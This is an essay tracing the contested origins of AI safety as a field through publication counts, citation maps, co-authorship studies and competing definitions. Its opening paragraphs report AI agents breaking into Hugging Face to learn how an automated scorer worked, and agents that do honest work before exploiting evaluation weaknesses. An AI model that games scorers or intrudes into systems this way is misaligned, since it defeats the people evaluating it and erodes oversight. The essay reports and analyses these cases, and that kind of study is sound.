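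In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. According to The Decoder, METR also urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Aviation and other dangerous industries have long had investigators of this kind.

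Detection of cheating is still weak. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes the usual approach as asking a language model to read another model's reasoning afterwards and judge whether it cheated. *BenchShield* (2026) instead applies formal models, a tool of software verification, to the systems that run evaluations. In the runs it examines, agents tended to do honest work first and exploit a weakness later, so checking only the starting conditions and the final answer would have missed the cheating.

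### What governments and scientists count as one field

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus in 2026. The Consensus treats reward hacking, attacks on chatbots, safety cases, formal verification and loss of control as parts of technical AI safety. Its chapter on building systems opens with a warning from Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper that society will reject autonomous agents unless they can be made safe. The document complements the International AI Safety Report and takes its overall structure from that report's 2025 edition. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and 29 governments support it.

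Governments have been less consistent about using the word "safety". In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, giving more prominence to crime and national security. That June the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. South Korea and Japan still had AI Safety Institutes when staff from those institutes contributed to the Singapore Consensus. We can learn little about research from either change, since robustness specialists and alignment researchers were already working on the same models.

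The merger includes both people and ideas from the robustness stream. Katherine Lee and Matthew Jagielski, who worked with Carlini on the 2023 attacks, now work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both contributed to the Singapore Consensus, as did Hendrycks and Gleave. Russell, Tegmark and the security researcher Dawn Song sat on its steering committee. These researchers also share methods, and those who want to know whether a model will stay aligned now routinely attack it.

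AI safety has taken up the ideas of software assurance more than it has involved the field's researchers. The Singapore Consensus cites Habli on safety cases, but none of its contributors is from York. It also covers only general-purpose AI and expressly excludes self-driving cars, which many safety engineers work on. Shared terms can also hide differences between the fields. In "AI control", researchers look for safeguards that would hold even against a scheming model, while in Leveson's method "control" means any command or constraint, as Mylius has to explain.

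Specialists in control theory and formal verification have helped write proposals such as guaranteed safe AI, but nobody can yet apply the strongest guarantees to the models that other researchers study. The gap between established methods and their use in AI is more serious for safety cases, because these are already in company policies. Clymer's and Buhl's groups justified safety cases by their record in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record supports using them for AI only if developers also adopt the techniques behind it.

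## What publication records and definitions say about the lineage

The Singapore Consensus treats attacks on chatbots, safety cases and loss of control as parts of one field, but a single field can have several origins. Some researchers have tried to describe AI safety by collecting and counting its papers. Their figures depend heavily on what each team searched for, so they are not neutral evidence about where the field came from.

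### What the search terms let in

The best-known numbers for the engineering account come from the 2025 review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word related to a stage of a system's life. They found 2,666 papers, and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They discarded 86% of the total, including papers that stated no need for safe algorithms and those about one narrow application, which left 383.

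They used a program to group words that often occur together in titles and abstracts, which produced four clusters: safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, adversarial attacks, and human and social concerns such as trust. When they sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed, the largest group dealt with noise and outliers (data points far from the rest). They consider the clusters "a strong reason" to see AI safety as a natural extension of older safety practice. The supervised learning cluster, for instance, reminds them of reliability engineering.

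However, "robust" has its own history in statistics, where it describes a method that a few bad data points hardly affect. A paper on classifiers that cope with mislabelled images would match the search even if nobody involved had read any reliability engineering. The papers left after screening all mention safety, but mentioning safety in an introduction doesn't show where a method came from.

A paper's topic doesn't show why it was written. Two of the most cited papers on noise and outliers, Hendrycks and Gimpel's on detecting a network's mistakes and Hendrycks and Dietterich's on corrupted images, look like reliability engineering. But Hendrycks credits a career adviser from the effective altruism movement for his focus on AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute helped fund the work on corrupted images.

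The review's rule against narrow applications would exclude many papers by safety engineers, who usually assure the safety of one system for one use. The review also underrepresents the futurists, because it leaves out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of their discussion takes place.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later showed, unintentionally, how much the sources matter. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), they combined the same 383 papers with 1,397 others collected from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The organisations include MIRI, Bostrom's institute, Anthropic and a robotics laboratory, but not York's assurance programme. The most common risk was now "system misspecification", which covers poor design choices and unreliable benchmarks. A different result is not surprising, since almost four fifths of the papers were new. But the new sources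 may not be the only reason, because the categories had also changed and each paper could now belong to three of them.

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched for work published between 1985 and 2019, using a separate query for each topic. They adjusted the queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. This limits the number of irrelevant papers, but it doesn't show how many relevant ones the queries missed. The table compares three of their queries with the terms that earlier researchers used.

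| Topic | What a paper had to contain | Earlier work under another name |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" | Dalvi and colleagues on "adversarial classification" (2004) |
| Safe exploration | "AI" and "safe exploration" | Perkins and Barto on "safe reinforcement learning" (2002) |
| Distribution shift | "artificial intelligence", "distributional shift", and either "generalization" or "safety" | Shimodaira on "covariate shift" (2000) |

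Juric and colleagues report a significant increase in research since 2015. Much of it is surely real, but Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples only in 2013, so a search for that phrase would show growth afterwards regardless of earlier work by spam researchers. Software assurance is even less well represented, because Juric and colleagues left out verifiability when they couldn't find a query that gave clean enough results. Their query for AI *ethics* also included "friendly AI", and "superintelligence" together with "risk", so much of the futurists' general writing counted as ethics. This makes the technical part of the field look less futurist than it would have under another scheme.

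Timeline histories have a similar weakness. One that begins in 2005 with the founding of the Future of Humanity Institute leaves out Rushby's report to NASA, Heger's worst-case learning and the first papers on spam filters. Robustness then appears only when people connected with the institute or its allies take it up, so it looks like a late branch of their work. Timelines also favour organisations and grants, which have clear dates, over methods that control engineers improved gradually over decades.

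### What citations and co-authors add

Citations are better evidence of descent than shared words. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science that groups papers by their citation links. They looked for clusters in which safety terms were common, then checked them by reading samples of titles and abstracts. Eight clusters qualified, containing 15,197 papers in total. Three of them, totaling 6,154 papers, were on robustness, and the largest of these dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples.

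They also found a separate cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risks and the future. Its most cited work is *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes next, followed by Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

The literature on adversarial examples thus lies apart from the futurists' literature, which supports the view that it had a separate origin. "Concrete Problems" lies on the futurists' side, which seems to support the philosophical account, and Toner and Acharya describe the paper as an attempt to turn philosophical concerns into technical problems. But its reference list draws mostly on machine learning, statistics and control theory, so its place on the map probably has more to do with who cited it later. The clusters show which papers have citations in common, but not which papers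 influenced which.

Toner and Acharya also examined research on reward learning, in which a machine works out its objective from people. They judged that much of this work had motives other than alignment, such as making robots respond better to individual users, although alignment researchers rely on it. The three most cited works in this area date from 2000 to 2009. One is a paper on inverse reinforcement learning that Stuart Russell wrote with Andrew Ng, long before Russell began to campaign on the risks of AI.

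The map also omits most of the statisticians' work on distributional shift, because Toner and Acharya left that term out of their keywords on the grounds that researchers use it across machine learning. Their robustness clusters contain almost no papers from before 2014, although researchers had been attacking spam filters for ten years by then. The papers on those attacks are presumably in other clusters. The clusters are also unstable, since an update to the map replaced all eight with similar but not identical ones before Toner and Acharya published.

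Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study is the most statistically careful of these projects, but it measures a different divide, the one between safety and ethics research. They used keywords to sort 6,442 papers, published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, into those two groups, and 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. An engineer who studies robustness and a futurist who fears extinction both count as safety researchers here, so the figure cannot show how far apart those two are. The data also start too late to show anything about origins.

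In one of their tables, 8,401 of the 9,634 people whose papers matched only safety keywords appear on a single paper in the collection. Many may be students or have published elsewhere, but the figure is not evidence that most people who write about these subjects belong to one close community.

A better test, which none of these studies performs, would be to trace citations back from pre-2016 papers in both traditions and record whether each citing paper used the cited paper's method or only mentioned it.

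### The argument for a single lineage

Two works from 2024 describe the futurist side as a connected movement. One of them, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), traces the origins of the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, and examines how they spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

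The other work, by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their argument that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI are rooted in eugenics. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they regard as closely related.

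We can build an argument for a single lineage from this material:

1. The people who work on AI safety came from a few overlapping communities.
2. The same donors paid for their work.
3. They developed their ideas in the same forums.
4. A field whose people, money and forums overlap this much has one intellectual descent.

The claim about people is true of an important group, the circle around Karnofsky and Amodei, but it covers the whole field only if "AI safety" means this group and others like it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote Ahmed and colleagues' description of AI safety practitioners as people interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Anyone who selects researchers by that interest will find that many came from communities that share it, and will leave out Heger, Shimodaira and Biggio. Ahmed and colleagues say that they will not explore parallel communities in depth.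 That is a reasonable limit for a study of one community, but it means the study can't be used as evidence that the others were unimportant.

Funding is weaker evidence that this research grew out of concern about extinction. Russell and Liang had published on related subjects before Open Philanthropy funded them, and public agencies had supported much of the earlier engineering work. Toner and Acharya also found rapid growth in Chinese robustness papers between 2018 and 2020, and American donors worried about extinction seem unlikely to explain much of that growth.

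The evidence on where researchers published partly undermines the conclusion. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk as "building their own intellectual ecosystem" outside academia. If that is right, people who published through ordinary academic channels were mostly part of a separate discussion. In Juric and colleagues' count, the journals with the most technical safety papers were *Expert Systems with Applications* (249) and *IEEE Access* (237), neither of which is a futurist outlet. However, the count includes a great deal of work on explaining AI decisions, which may account for many of these papers.

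Even if the first three premises held everywhere, the last would not follow, because a single team can draw on separate traditions, as the team behind the 2017 backflip experiment did. Ahmed and colleagues themselves write that the three ideas "brought multiple communities under the umbrella" of AI safety. This describes separate groups joining, which is nearly the opposite of a single line of descent.

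Gebru and Torres's thesis doesn't depend on the single-lineage argument, because it is about why people want to build AGI. Their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, contrasts AGI with systems that have specific applications and that people can evaluate by "standard engineering principles". They argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety, so they treat the engineers' tradition as a standard that AGI fails to meet. That would be odd if they thought the two had the same origin.

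Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* asks whether the label is informative. It may help describe people who belong to more than one of the movements, but it is too broad to show which ideas influenced which papers.

### Three definitions, three histories

The disagreement over Ahmed and colleagues' sample is about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three conceptions, each of which implies a different history of the field. The one they prefer includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Another limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. The "Engineering Conception" includes a project to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering to AI.

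| Conception | A possible starting point | Work that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Rushby's report to NASA (1988) | Shimodaira on covariate shift, Szegedy and colleagues on adversarial examples |
| Catastrophe | Good on ultraintelligent machines (1965) | Rushby, Mars rovers, spam filters |
| Engineering method | Rushby's report to NASA (1988) | Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence |

The definition based on harm is the broadest, but the top row still has gaps because this definition depends on a project's aim. Neither Shimodaira nor Szegedy's team set out to prevent harm, so their papers were not AI safety research under this definition when they appeared, even though safety researchers later found them useful.

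Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a concept that explains what the field's main projects have in common and helps to reduce harm. They think the Engineering Conception does neither. One central question is whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, and they don't think engineering methods are the best way to answer it. Funders and governments that adopted this conception would automatically give such work low priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry about this especially for autonomous AI, for which they see no precedent in traditional safety engineering.

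They reject the conception based on catastrophe for similar reasons. Much technical work concerns both present and future systems. They point out that language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because of the text they learned from. Counting research on only one of these as AI safety would be arbitrary.

These arguments are about which concept people *should* use, so they don't settle the history. Engineering methods may have been one of the field's sources even if they can't cover all of it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that work on distribution shift and adversarial attacks "can be understood" as an effort to make components more reliable. But that description can fit a paper even if nobody involved in it had any contact with reliability engineers, so this too is only a resemblance.

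They do make one historical claim, that the conception of AI safety based on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". This fits the evidence that Yampolskiy and MIRI were early users of the phrase. If the claim is right, the futurists may have named the field even though engineers and statisticians had started much of the work.

### Older work under a newer name

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has expanded. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to broaden over time. In the 1970s "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. The word later spread to new settings, such as offices and the internet (Haslam's "horizontal creep"), and to milder acts, such as unrepeated or unintentional ones (his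 "vertical creep").

Fearnley and Habli, both at the University of York, start from the common safety science definition that a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to include milder effects on people's mental wellbeing. They mostly attribute this to the technology, because older systems could not cause such harms, or could not cause them on such a scale.

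On this account, the engineers' concept came first and the futurists' concerns joined it later. But Fearnley and Habli chose safety science as their baseline partly because other researchers, including Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, had already described AI safety as an extension of it, so their result isn't independent evidence for that claim. The history of a term can also differ from the history of the research it describes. Yudkowsky's institute was working on what it called "friendly AI" before "AI safety" was in common use. When futurists adopted the newer term, they renamed existing work, which is different from engineers gradually widening their idea of harm.

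It is also debatable whether extinction is a new kind of harm, since it would be an extreme harm to human health. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of people's ability to create value and meaning. Those losses go beyond what a safety engineer normally assesses.

Robustness research seems to have changed its label too, although Fearnley and Habli do not discuss this. By 2017, Goodfellow and others at OpenAI were describing errors such as a network mistaking a dog for an ostrich as a concrete problem in AI safety, even though such a mistake harms nobody's health, property or environment. Juric and colleagues counted work from as early as 1985 as part of the field, although the label only came into common use decades later.

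Somebody can add ancestors to the engineering account simply by reclassifying old papers. But a paper can be an ancestor of AI safety without having been AI safety research. Shimodaira was not trying to make AI safe, but Shimodaira's work had a traceable influence on "Concrete Problems". Muehlhauser applied the new label to John Fox's older work on AI in medicine, but the label alone did not show that anyone in the later field had learned from that work.
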